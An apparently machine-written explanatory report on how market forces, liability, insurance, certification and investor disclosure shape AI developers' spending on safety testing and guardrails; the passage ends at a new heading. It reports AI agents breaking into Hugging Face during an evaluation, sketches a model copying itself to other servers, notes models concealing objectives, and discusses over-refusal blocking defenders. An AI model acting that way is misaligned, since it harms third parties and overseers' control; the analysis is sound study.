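# Market incentives and AI risk management: when commercial pressure supports or undermines safety testing and safeguards

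## What decides how much a developer spends on finding and reducing risks?

AI risk management means finding out what harm an AI system could do and making that harm less likely or less severe. Private companies build most of the leading systems, and they pay for this work from the same budgets that fund research, computing power and sales. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that a few jurisdictions require some of this work by law, but most of it is still voluntary. How much a developer spends therefore depends heavily on what the spending earns or saves. Customers may pay more for a safer product, or may not care. Investors and insurers may ask for evidence of testing, courts may make the company compensate people it has harmed, and a large buyer may refuse to sign a contract without certain safeguards.

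Developers spend money on both identifying and mitigating risks. Risk identification means finding out what harm a system could do by testing it, monitoring its use and analysing incidents. Risk mitigation means reducing the chance or size of that harm. Much of it consists of guardrails, or safeguards on a model and its use, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who gets access, and monitoring. The distinction matters because a company may be willing to fix the problems it knows about but still have reasons not to look for more. Bengio and colleagues caution that a risk testers failed to find is not necessarily low, since testers with little access or few resources often miss faults.

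### The care model

Economists who study accidents start from a simple model. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The total cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, works through an example in which an accident causes a loss of 100. The table below gives his figures, with an added last column for a firm that bears only half of the loss.

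| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Total cost to a firm bearing half the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and removes 5 of expected harm, while high care costs another 3 but removes only 2 more. Moderate care still leaves a 10% chance of an accident, so a developer is not necessarily spending too little on safety just because it could spend more.

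A company, however, chooses by its own costs. If it bears a share s of the harm, it minimises x + s·p(x)h. A firm that bears none of the harm (s = 0) spends nothing on care, because care would bring it no return. The firm in the last column bears half the harm, and its cheapest option is still to take no care. Moderate care becomes cheaper only once the firm bears more than 60% of the harm. Where a firm can adjust its care by small amounts, the shortfall is more gradual. The firm stops spending when the last dollar of care saves it one dollar, and if it bears half the harm, that last dollar saves society two dollars.

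No AI developer could fill in such a table with confidence. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, so p(x) is largely guesswork. The model is still useful for seeing whether an incentive would raise or lower a developer's spending on finding and reducing risks.

### Why the developer bears only part of the harm

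Some of the harm may fall on people who neither buy nor sell the product, which economists call an externality. The price doesn't include this harm, so neither the buyer nor the seller has a financial reason to reduce it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that enables people to create intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the cost of developing the product doesn't include. They argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Liability may not correct this, because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility, and it is unclear how existing law will divide it among them. Competition weakens the incentive further, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers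 to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues say only that companies "may" lack sufficient incentive, and they don't estimate how large the shortfall is. They also note that better scientific evidence about the risks would not by itself fix these incentives.

Even a company that is legally responsible for all of h cannot pay out more than it has. A company is judgment-proof when its assets are worth less than the harm it may cause, and it then counts the value of its assets instead of h when deciding how much to spend on reducing risk. Shavell (2008) writes in *Liability for Accidents* that individuals and firms often cause harm well beyond their assets. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout (2025) asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20bn. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net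 assets in the hundreds of billions. A start-up such as Mistral, then valued at about $6bn on annual revenue of roughly $30m, probably could not, so a $20bn disaster would cost its owners no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.) Valuations in this industry change quickly, so which companies could survive such a liability may well have changed since.

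Insurance can also shrink the developer's share of the loss, which weakens its incentive to take care. This effect is called moral hazard. Suppose an insurer covers everything that a developer's coding agent breaks but cannot see how many tests the developer runs before each release. The developer can then save money by cutting tests without exposing itself to extra loss. If the insurer can see the tests and sets the premium equal to the expected harm, the developer again pays x + p(x)h and has every reason to choose the right level of care, as Shavell shows. Trout's wider theory of insurance covers which of these outcomes is more likely.

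A developer's spending on safety also depends on what its customers can find out. Developers know what safety problems arose during development and how a model performed on internal evaluations, but Bengio and colleagues report that much of this information never leaves the company. A business choosing between two chatbots may be unable to tell which was tested more thoroughly. If it cannot tell, it will not pay extra for the better-tested one, even if a failure would harm its own staff.

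### Why a developer may prefer not to know

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm knows its risks and only has to decide what to do about them. Learning about a risk is a separate investment, worthwhile only if the firm learns early enough to change a decision. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) models a firm whose activity may turn out to be safe or dangerous. The firm can find out which beforehand or stay ignorant.

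Suppose such a firm bears half of the harm in the table above. Suppose also that the loss of 100 is only an average, that the true loss is equally likely to be 20 or 180, and that a test would reveal which. The firm takes moderate care if it learns that the loss would be 180, but no care if it learns that the loss would be 20 or doesn't run the test. The test lowers the firm's expected cost from 7.5 to 6.75 and society's from 15 to 12, so the firm would pay at most 0.75 for a test that is worth 3 to society.

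Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise earlier work by Shavell and by Kaplow and Shavell, who found that firms have the right incentive to learn about their risks under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, a firm pays only if its care fell below a required standard, and its incentive to learn depends on how courts set that standard. Kaplow and Shavell argue that firms may even spend too much on information under this rule. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to the analysis. A fully insured firm that stays ignorant is protected both against accidents and against finding out that it is one of the more dangerous firms, which can make ignorance the better choice for a firm that dislikes risk.

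A company does not have to fix or disclose risks it does not know about, which gives it a reason not to look for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, used a model to show that firms learn more about their products when disclosure is voluntary. A firm can then test, advertise a good result and withhold a bad one, and customers cannot be sure whether its silence means a bad result or no test. If the law requires the firm to publish whatever it finds, a bad result will reduce its sales, so the test is worth less to it and it tests less. Customers gain from disclosure but lose from the reduced testing, and either effect can be larger. Polinsky and Shavell's 2006 working paper reports the same result under negligence, but under strict liability the two disclosure rules are equivalent. The model is about ordinary product risks, but a law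 that made AI developers publish every worrying test result without making them run the tests would seem to discourage testing in the same way.

Fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from sharing what they know about risks. At an AI risk workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants asked what would protect a developer that disclosed a dangerous scenario before it had a mitigation in place. Some suggested a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes liability for a firm that meets a stated standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes how, without good incentives to share, companies and their insurers sometimes respond to an incident by turning to lawyers rather than safety engineers and suppressing the forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, and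 the paper applies it to AI by analogy.

There is less direct evidence from AI companies, and it is harder to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed about their risks. Disclosures covered most system failures, but they covered fraud only after pressure had reached the company itself, as one would expect if companies report the harms that threaten them. Amazon and Apple fit this pattern less well. Even when their AI systems injured workers or failed users in ways that also harmed the company, a disclosure of that type of risk was rarely in force (in 8 of 150 incidents at Amazon and 12 of 72 at Apple). One possible explanation in the study is that a harm may have to be large relative to the company before it leads to disclosure. Companies may also know about risks they don't disclose, so these numbers are weak evidence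 of how much effort they put into finding risks.

Developers can also miss risks without any motive to do so. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), found that they were better at spotting risks tied to the product's intended use than at anticipating broader harms to society. The study attributes this to a lack of guidance and a fast-changing field. Financial incentives could also explain it, because a company that looked only for risks to its own finances would show much the same pattern.

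### Customers and strangers

Who the victims are strongly affects how much of the harm comes back to the seller. Shavell illustrates this with a product that costs 10 to make. Without care, each unit carries an expected accident loss of 9. Care costs 2 per unit and reduces that loss to 3. If there is no liability and the victims are the buyers themselves, an informed buyer adds the expected loss to the price, compares 10 + 9 = 19 with 12 + 3 = 15, and chooses the careful seller. If the losses fall on strangers instead, still without liability, the buyer compares only the prices, 10 and 12, and chooses the careless seller.

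Trout combines this distinction with the size and frequency of accidents. A product accident harms the developer's own customers, and a third-party accident (Trout calls it a "non-product accident") harms parties other than the developer and its customers. The AI examples in the table are Trout's.

| | Product accident | Third-party accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A consumer follows faulty advice from a model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
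| **Large (over $100m), rare and sudden** | A company uses another firm's coding agent, which introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

The table covers only accidents because Trout leaves out deliberate attacks and misuse. It therefore omits people who make non-consensual images, even though their victims, like those in the right-hand column, have no part in the sale.

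Market pressure is strongest in the top left of the table, where the victims can take their business elsewhere and accidents are frequent enough that people hear about them. Reviewing the economic literature, Trout finds that liability is relatively less necessary for product accidents, because customers' willingness to pay already provides some of the incentive to prevent them. In the bottom right, the victims buy nothing from the developer, and the accident may never have happened before.

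The advantage of the left-hand column depends on what customers know. Shavell shows that if customers cannot compare the risks of different firms' products, no firm will pay for care that buyers fail to notice, and without liability the market does not protect even the firms' own customers. He expects commercial buyers to be fairly well informed, because they buy often and in quantity, and ordinary consumers to know much less about complicated products such as drugs and machines. He also doubts that people weigh very small probabilities well. This is a problem for the bottom left of the table, because a buyer of coding agents may know a lot about everyday bugs but almost nothing about the chance of a platform-wide shutdown.

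### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer can buy an independent evaluation, meaning an assessment by a body it does not control. The evaluation and the fixes it prompts would cost $25m and cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. Such an accident would do $5bn of harm, $1bn to the developer's customers and $4bn to other people.

The evaluation costs $25m and cuts expected harm from $100m a year to $50m, so it is clearly worthwhile for society. But it lowers customers' chance of a $1bn loss by only one percentage point, which is worth $10m to them. They would add at most that much to the price they pay, even if they fully understood and trusted the evaluation. A developer that faces no liability and has no other reason to act would therefore not spend the $25m.

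The other $40m of benefit goes to people who have no contract with the developer. Most of them could not know in advance that they were the ones at risk, so they cannot offer to pay for the evaluation. The developer would find the evaluation worth buying only if it had at least $2.5bn of the $5bn harm at stake, through its customers or in some other way. Customers would pay at most $10m for the evaluation, and those who never hear of it or do not believe it would pay nothing.

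## When do customers and investors pay for proof of safety?

The customers in the example above would pay up to $10m for an evaluation, but only if they could tell that it had made the product safer. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of used cars to show what happens when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Suppose the cars' quality varies evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times as much. Every car should then be sold. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars with a quality below 1 want to sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, and nobody pays 1. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

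AI sales have not collapsed in this way, because buyers can try a chatbot and see how well it writes. But a trial does not reveal some qualities, such as how the chatbot behaves in rare situations. Buyers pay for these according to the average quality on the market, so a developer that spends more than average on testing may never get its money back. Akerlof listed several market remedies that help good sellers stand out, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A certificate from an independent evaluator could do the same for a careful AI developer.

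### How certification can spread through a market

Suppose three developers sell coding agents that each do work worth $200,000 a year to a business. The agents differ only in how much damage a buyer should expect from their mistakes. Each developer knows the expected damage for its own agent, but buyers know only the average, which is $40,000 a year. An independent evaluator will measure and certify an agent's expected damage for $5,000 per contract.

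| Developer | Expected damage to the buyer | Price with no certificates | Price once A has one | Price once A and B have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $160,000 | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| B | $40,000 | $160,000 | $145,000 | $160,000 |
| C | $70,000 | $160,000 | $145,000 | $130,000 |

A buys a certificate first, because it costs $5,000 and raises A's price by $30,000. Buyers now know that an agent without a certificate comes from B or C, whose expected damage averages $55,000, and they lower their offers to match. B had nothing to gain from a certificate at the start, but it now buys one to bring its price back to $160,000. That leaves C as the only seller without one, so buyers can work out that its agent is the worst. C's price has fallen by $30,000 per contract, even though no law forced anyone to disclose anything. Economists call this process unravelling. It also gives C a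 reason to build a safer agent, since any improvement it can prove will raise its price.

The process stalls easily. If only a quarter of customers understand the certificate, it adds an average of $7,500 to A's revenue per contract, which still covers the cost. B would gain only $3,750, so it does not get certified, and buyers cannot tell it from C. The process is also more likely to stall when certificates go out of date quickly. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. If A had to pay for a new evaluation every six months, its yearly cost would rise to $10,000 and it would not get certified either.

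The example also assumes that C cannot buy a flattering certificate, which is doubtful where evaluators depend on developers for their fees. And it assumes that every developer knows how dangerous its own product is, but Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company added that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (the degree to which a model does what its developer intends) "may decline as a result". Where developers don't know how dangerous their products are, a missing certificate may mean only that no reliable test is available.

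### Which buyers can demand proof

Polinsky and Shavell make the general case for relying on customers in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argue that people buy less of a product, or pay less for it, once they learn that it is dangerous, so makers of widely sold products have good reason to make them safe even without the threat of lawsuits. In their view, the extra safety from liability may not be worth its legal costs. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence was too thin to show that liability adds little to safety, and that the argument gave too little weight to compensating injured people. Customers also learn about some dangers from lawsuits, which makes it harder to treat the market as a substitute for litigation.

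This kind of market pressure works only if buyers bear the harm, understand the evidence about it, and can switch to another supplier. Accidents that harm third parties don't meet the first condition. In the certification example, prices would stay the same no matter how much harm strangers suffered.

Even big companies find evidence of AI safety hard to understand. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) write in *AI Governance through Markets* that large business customers are unsure how to measure or reduce the risks of the AI systems they adopt. A certificate could help them only if they knew what it meant. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed AI auditors and testers for a July 2025 report, which Computer Weekly summarises in *Ada Lovelace*. The institute found no universally accepted standard for assessing AI systems and no agreement on who should write one.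 Participants from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to do it. If each organisation issued its own label, buyers would have to work out which issuers to trust.

AI customers can often switch suppliers easily. Yeni Şafak reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. On Vercel, a platform that software developers use to reach many models, freely downloadable models rose from 13% of text traffic in April 2026 to more than half in August. Customers who can switch this quickly could punish a careless developer by leaving, but they could also leave a careful one for a cheaper competitor. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel, so some buyers do pay much more for a product they prefer, though the figures don't show whether safety influenced their choice.

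Demand for proof of safety also depends on how AI products enter a company. Anthropic told investors that it treats individual users as a route to business sales, because people who like Claude, its chatbot, go on to recommend it at work. These employees know from experience that Claude is useful, but they are poorly placed to judge how often it fails in rare situations. By contrast, The New Republic reports that two business customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Buyers of that size can get test results privately by asking for them. Smaller customers benefit if the developer then fixes a fault in the model that everyone uses, but they may never see the results.

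### What buyers say and what they buy

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, has studied demand for independent evaluation, which it calls external assurance. The main conclusion of its *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* is that organisations use too little of it given its value. Demand comes from regulation, liability and market expectations. The coalition attributes weak demand partly to low awareness of AI risks and of what evaluators can do about them, and partly to the uneven quality of evaluators. Evaluators also struggle to get access to the systems and documents they need. Pressure from buyers might persuade developers to grant access, but Partnership on AI thinks more direct government action may be needed.

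These problems reinforce one another. Without access, evaluators produce shallow reports that buyers have little reason to pay for, so few developers go to the trouble of granting access. A single large buyer, or a law, could end this cycle by requiring a thorough evaluation, but a small buyer who insisted on one would probably just lose the supplier.

The practitioners interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute were more pessimistic about the market on its own. The institute accepted that companies might adopt evaluation voluntarily to protect their reputation, win customers' trust or reassure investors. But the practitioners said the incentive was too weak without regulation, and liability in particular. One of them, who worked on certifying AI audits, thought the simplest solution was to make audits mandatory. People who sell audits would profit from such a rule, which is a reason to discount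 their advice. Their account of weak demand is more believable, because sellers are usually reluctant to admit that few people want their product.

Companies repeatedly name risk as an obstacle to using AI. Tomei and colleagues describe uncertainty about AI risks as a major barrier to adoption by large firms, and they expect companies to pay for insurance, audits and other services that reduce it. But companies that worry about these risks may still buy AI. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before. Existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Either the barrier was lower than companies said, or Anthropic reassured them. Sales figures can't show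 which, because they don't record what buyers asked for before signing.

Tomei and colleagues note that AI providers, to keep up their sales, have resorted to offering customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses or legal claims. These resemble the guarantees in Akerlof's list. A guarantee is expensive for a seller that expects its product to fail often, so offering one is a sign of confidence. An indemnity also moves the covered losses back to the developer, which gives the developer a reason to test. But a customer with an indemnity has less need of an evaluation, and the promise is worth only as much as the developer can pay. Indemnities may therefore increase testing inside the company while reducing the demand for independent proof of safety.

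Certificates are a more direct measure of what sellers think buyers want. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including how it assesses risks and who is responsible for them. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurer that employs Trout, has its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. The number of certificates is still only a rough measure of demand. A company may want one to prepare for regulation or to pass a customer's supplier questionnaire, and neither motive means that anyone will pay more for a safer model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also covers the management system, not any particular model's behaviour, so a well-organised company could hold one while selling a model with a serious undiscovered fault.

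Two car industry examples that the Ada Lovelace Institute uses suggest what can happen when companies take the lead. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seat belt in 1959, and Volvo waived its patent rights. Other manufacturers adopted the design, and regulation followed. In its emissions scandal, Volkswagen used its internal standards to cover up what it was doing. Volvo's customers could see a seat belt and understand its purpose, but Volkswagen's customers had no way to measure the exhaust from their own cars. An AI buyer who wants to know how a developer tested its model is mostly in the same position as Volkswagen's customers.

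### What investors can see

An investor owns part of everything the company stands to lose, including lost sales, fines and court awards, and so might demand proof of safety that customers don't care about. Tomei and colleagues count due diligence, meaning the checks investors make before committing money, among four market mechanisms for governing AI. The others are insurance, auditing and procurement. They describe how an investor should value a risky project with the formula

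RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, which measures how widely it might vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of that variation. RAV stands for risk-adjusted value.

Suppose an investor values a project at its expected return minus λ times its standard deviation, where λ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The project has an expected return of $100m and a standard deviation of $40m, and a $3m evaluation would reduce the standard deviation to $30m. If λ is 0.5, the evaluation raises the project's value from $80m to $82m, so the investor should ask for it. If λ is 0.1, the evaluation lowers the value from $96m to $94m. Tomei and colleagues argue that λ is low when investors are very enthusiastic about AI. If so, investors would pay least for proof of safety during a boom, when developers are likely to be building fastest.

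E(X) covers only private returns, so it leaves out harm to third parties unless courts, regulators or angry customers make the company bear some of the cost. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. An investor choosing between the two can therefore ignore that risk. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society, and they want standardised disclosures so that investors can make comparisons.

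Public investors can now read one frontier developer's account of its own risks in the prospectus that Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has also applied to sell shares, but CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the filing is confidential, and Yeni Şafak reports that the company plans to delay its listing until 2027. Private investors in OpenAI may have seen its test results during due diligence, but outsiders cannot know what those investors asked for.

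Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies commonly disclose many risks before they go public, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Disclosing a risk also gives a company some protection if shareholders later complain that they were misled. Careful and careless developers both want that protection, so investors cannot tell them apart by the length of the list. Investors cannot rely on the regulator to check for them either, because the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Securities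 and Exchange Commission has not passed judgement on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus.

A prospectus is also written for people who might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic told everyone else little about the risks they face, and he calls for a second document for the public. As the care model would predict, the prospectus treats harm to strangers largely as something that could damage Anthropic's business by hurting its reputation, raising its legal costs or prompting new regulation.

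Anthropic said that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without such measures. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its views on AI safety could bring it "political backlash". An investor who cared only about returns could read both warnings as reasons to spend less on safety. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic expected the investors it was courting to see that willingness as a drawback. It did disclose that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay is more convincing than a general promise, because a developer that didn't care about security would have had no reason to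 delay.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly despite its published warnings. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports a final price of $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and an increase in the number of shares on offer from 825 million to about 980 million. The shares closed the first day at just over $97, 17% above the final price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), but had fallen to $86.87 by the following Monday (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). These prices do not show that investors ignored the risks, because Anthropic set the price range two weeks after publishing its warnings and the range may already have included a discount for them. Nobody knows what investors would have paid if Anthropic had tested its models less.

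Share prices could eventually provide better evidence. Researchers often measure how investors judge an accident by comparing the company's share price with the rest of the market on the day the news breaks. They could not do this for Anthropic until November 2026, and they still cannot for OpenAI. Alphabet has been public for years, but its share price depends so heavily on advertising that an incident involving one of its models might barely move it.

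Outside shareholders would have trouble changing Anthropic's safety policy. The company's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting arrangements make that promise more credible because outside shareholders cannot use their votes to force a faster release, though they cannot force more testing either. They can still influence the company mainly through its share price, which affects how cheaply Anthropic can raise money and what its employees' shares are worth.

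### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). The direct victim was a third party, so OpenAI's customers would have had a reason to leave only if they saw the breach as a sign of how OpenAI's agents might behave in their own systems or how carefully OpenAI supervised its work.

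Reported sales give no sign that many customers left. A month after the breach, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40bn. By the end of September the figure was close to $70bn, according to *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026). Both figures come from press reports, not published accounts. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the number. The two reports may also have measured different things, since an increase of three-quarters in under seven weeks is very large.

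Even accurate figures would not show how customers reacted to the breach, because there is only one case and no control group. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July, the same month as the attack, which could have brought in a lot of new business. thezvi thinks OpenAI gained on Anthropic that quarter because its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was impressive and Anthropic's recent models were less popular. Revenue might have grown even faster without the breach.

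Rival developers are a poor control group for measuring how customers reacted to the breach. Anthropic would have been an obvious alternative for customers leaving OpenAI over safety, yet its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 47% in the quarter of the breach. That seems to be evidence against a large shift of customers, but with growth still at 47%, a small shift is possible. Anthropic has also warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. If so, the breach could have reduced every developer's sales without changing their market shares. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack even though its revenue was reportedly growing, so lost sales cannot have been its only reason to respond. A better test of customers' reactions would compare businesses whose contracts came up for renewal just after the breach with similar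 businesses that had renewed just before it.

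## Which guardrails do customers reward, and which do they resist?

A company that lets an AI agent read its email wants to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message or web page and the agent obeys them. The company will pay for a model that resists these attacks because it suffers if the agent sends confidential files to a stranger. But it gains almost nothing when the model refuses to help someone else build a weapon, and it may lose a little, because the filter that catches dangerous requests costs money to run and sometimes blocks harmless work.

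| Guardrail | Who gains most | What it costs the customer | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to prompt injection | The customer, whose data and accounts are at risk | Some extra checks and confirmations | Pays for it |
| Protection against data leaks | The customer | Limits on what the agent can open or send | Pays for it |
| Filters on offensive or embarrassing output | The business that offers the chatbot to the public | Some bland answers | Pays for it, if it can adjust the filter |
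| Refusal to help with weapons or hacking | People outside the sale | Wrongly refused requests | Most customers never notice, but some specialists object strongly |
| Monitoring of an agent's actions | Both the customer and outsiders | Interruptions, delay and computing cost | Mixed |
| Training against flattery | The user, in the long run | Less agreeable answers | May prefer the flattery |

Developers advertise the guardrails at the top of the table. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, claims that the model resists prompt injection better and causes fewer unauthorised transactions and data losses than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Businesses can easily see the value of these improvements.

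Guardrails that protect the customer can also weaken those that protect other people. Metz reported that Anthropic has introduced an option to retain none of a business customer's data. Customers with trade secrets have good reason to want this. But a developer that keeps no records cannot search them later for signs of misuse, so it has to catch misuse as it happens.

### What refusals and monitoring cost

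One guardrail, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, uses additional models to check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

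A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both unnecessary refusals and added computing. Their system first runs a lightweight check on signals that the main model already produces while it writes. If a conversation looks suspicious, a more accurate classifier examines it. Only this second check can lead to a refusal, so the first can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The system flagged 0.05% of conversations in a trial on live traffic, and in Anthropic's own attack tests it was at least as hard to break as the earlier designs. It needed less than a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design, which needed about 50% more than the original type. If the original still added 23.7%, the new system would add roughly 1%, although the classifiers in the two papers guarded different models.

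To see how this changes the incentive, suppose a developer handles a million conversations a day and spends $50m a year running its model. Each blocked conversation costs the user $2 in lost time, and customers pay $2 less as a result. Either filter would prevent $10m a year of expected harm to strangers. These amounts are invented, but the refusal rates and computing overheads are the ones given above.

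| | 2025 filter | 2026 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations blocked per day | 3,800 | 500 |
| Yearly cost of blocked work | $2.77m | $0.37m |
| Yearly cost of extra computing | $11.85m | $0.50m |
| Total yearly cost | $14.62m | $0.87m |

The 2025 filter costs more than the harm it prevents, so even a developer that had to pay for all the harm would leave it out. The 2026 filter is clearly worthwhile for society, but a developer that pays for none of the harm still loses $0.87m a year by using it. It would have to pay for about 9% of the harm to break even. Better engineering has greatly reduced the conflict with customers, and a fairly weak outside incentive could now be enough to get developers to use the filter.

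The 0.05% includes conversations that the filter correctly flagged, so the rate of false refusals is lower. Most of the flagged conversations could still be harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. If 20 conversations in a million were about building weapons, at least 480 of the 500 flagged would be harmless.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens or computer break-ins, but a biologist or a security researcher may do so every day. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many people who defend computer systems were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard model, completed just 1.5% of requests in a test of advanced security work, such as bypassing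 a login or combining several software flaws into a working attack. That made it close to useless for people who do this work for a living, though the result doesn't measure ordinary refusals because OpenAI designed the test around work it restricts.

Monitoring can interrupt customers' work and add to a developer's costs. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned users that the new model's safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no apparent connection to security. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review the paused action and continue, but when another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops. False alarms are therefore more disruptive for a business that leaves agents running overnight than for a person at a keyboard. OpenAI also monitors every task in which Astra uses tools, at what it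 calls "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

Customers may accept monitoring that interrupts an agent more readily than refusals, because a monitor that stops an agent from attacking a stranger's server can also stop it from deleting the customer's own files. OpenAI also says that Astra itself refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can refuse less while the monitoring around it interrupts more.

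### When a refusal blocks the defender

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models when it investigated the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, according to SC Media. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' filters blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) puts it. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Zhipu, and completed the analysis on their own computers.

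Hugging Face hosts many open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them. It also had reason to like GLM-5.2 because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left Hugging Face's own systems. But the refusals came before the switch, so neither reason accounts for them.

The episode also complicates the division between users who are hindered by refusals and outsiders who benefit from them. If a filter delays someone who is containing an attack, it also harms the people whose data that person is protecting. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI spent $1.2m, or about $1,300 per flaw, using a specialised model to find and prepare patches for 948 potential flaws in the core of Linux. Everyone who uses Linux benefits from a good patch without paying for it, so wrongly refusing a defender's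 request can also create an externality.

### Fewer restrictions for vetted users

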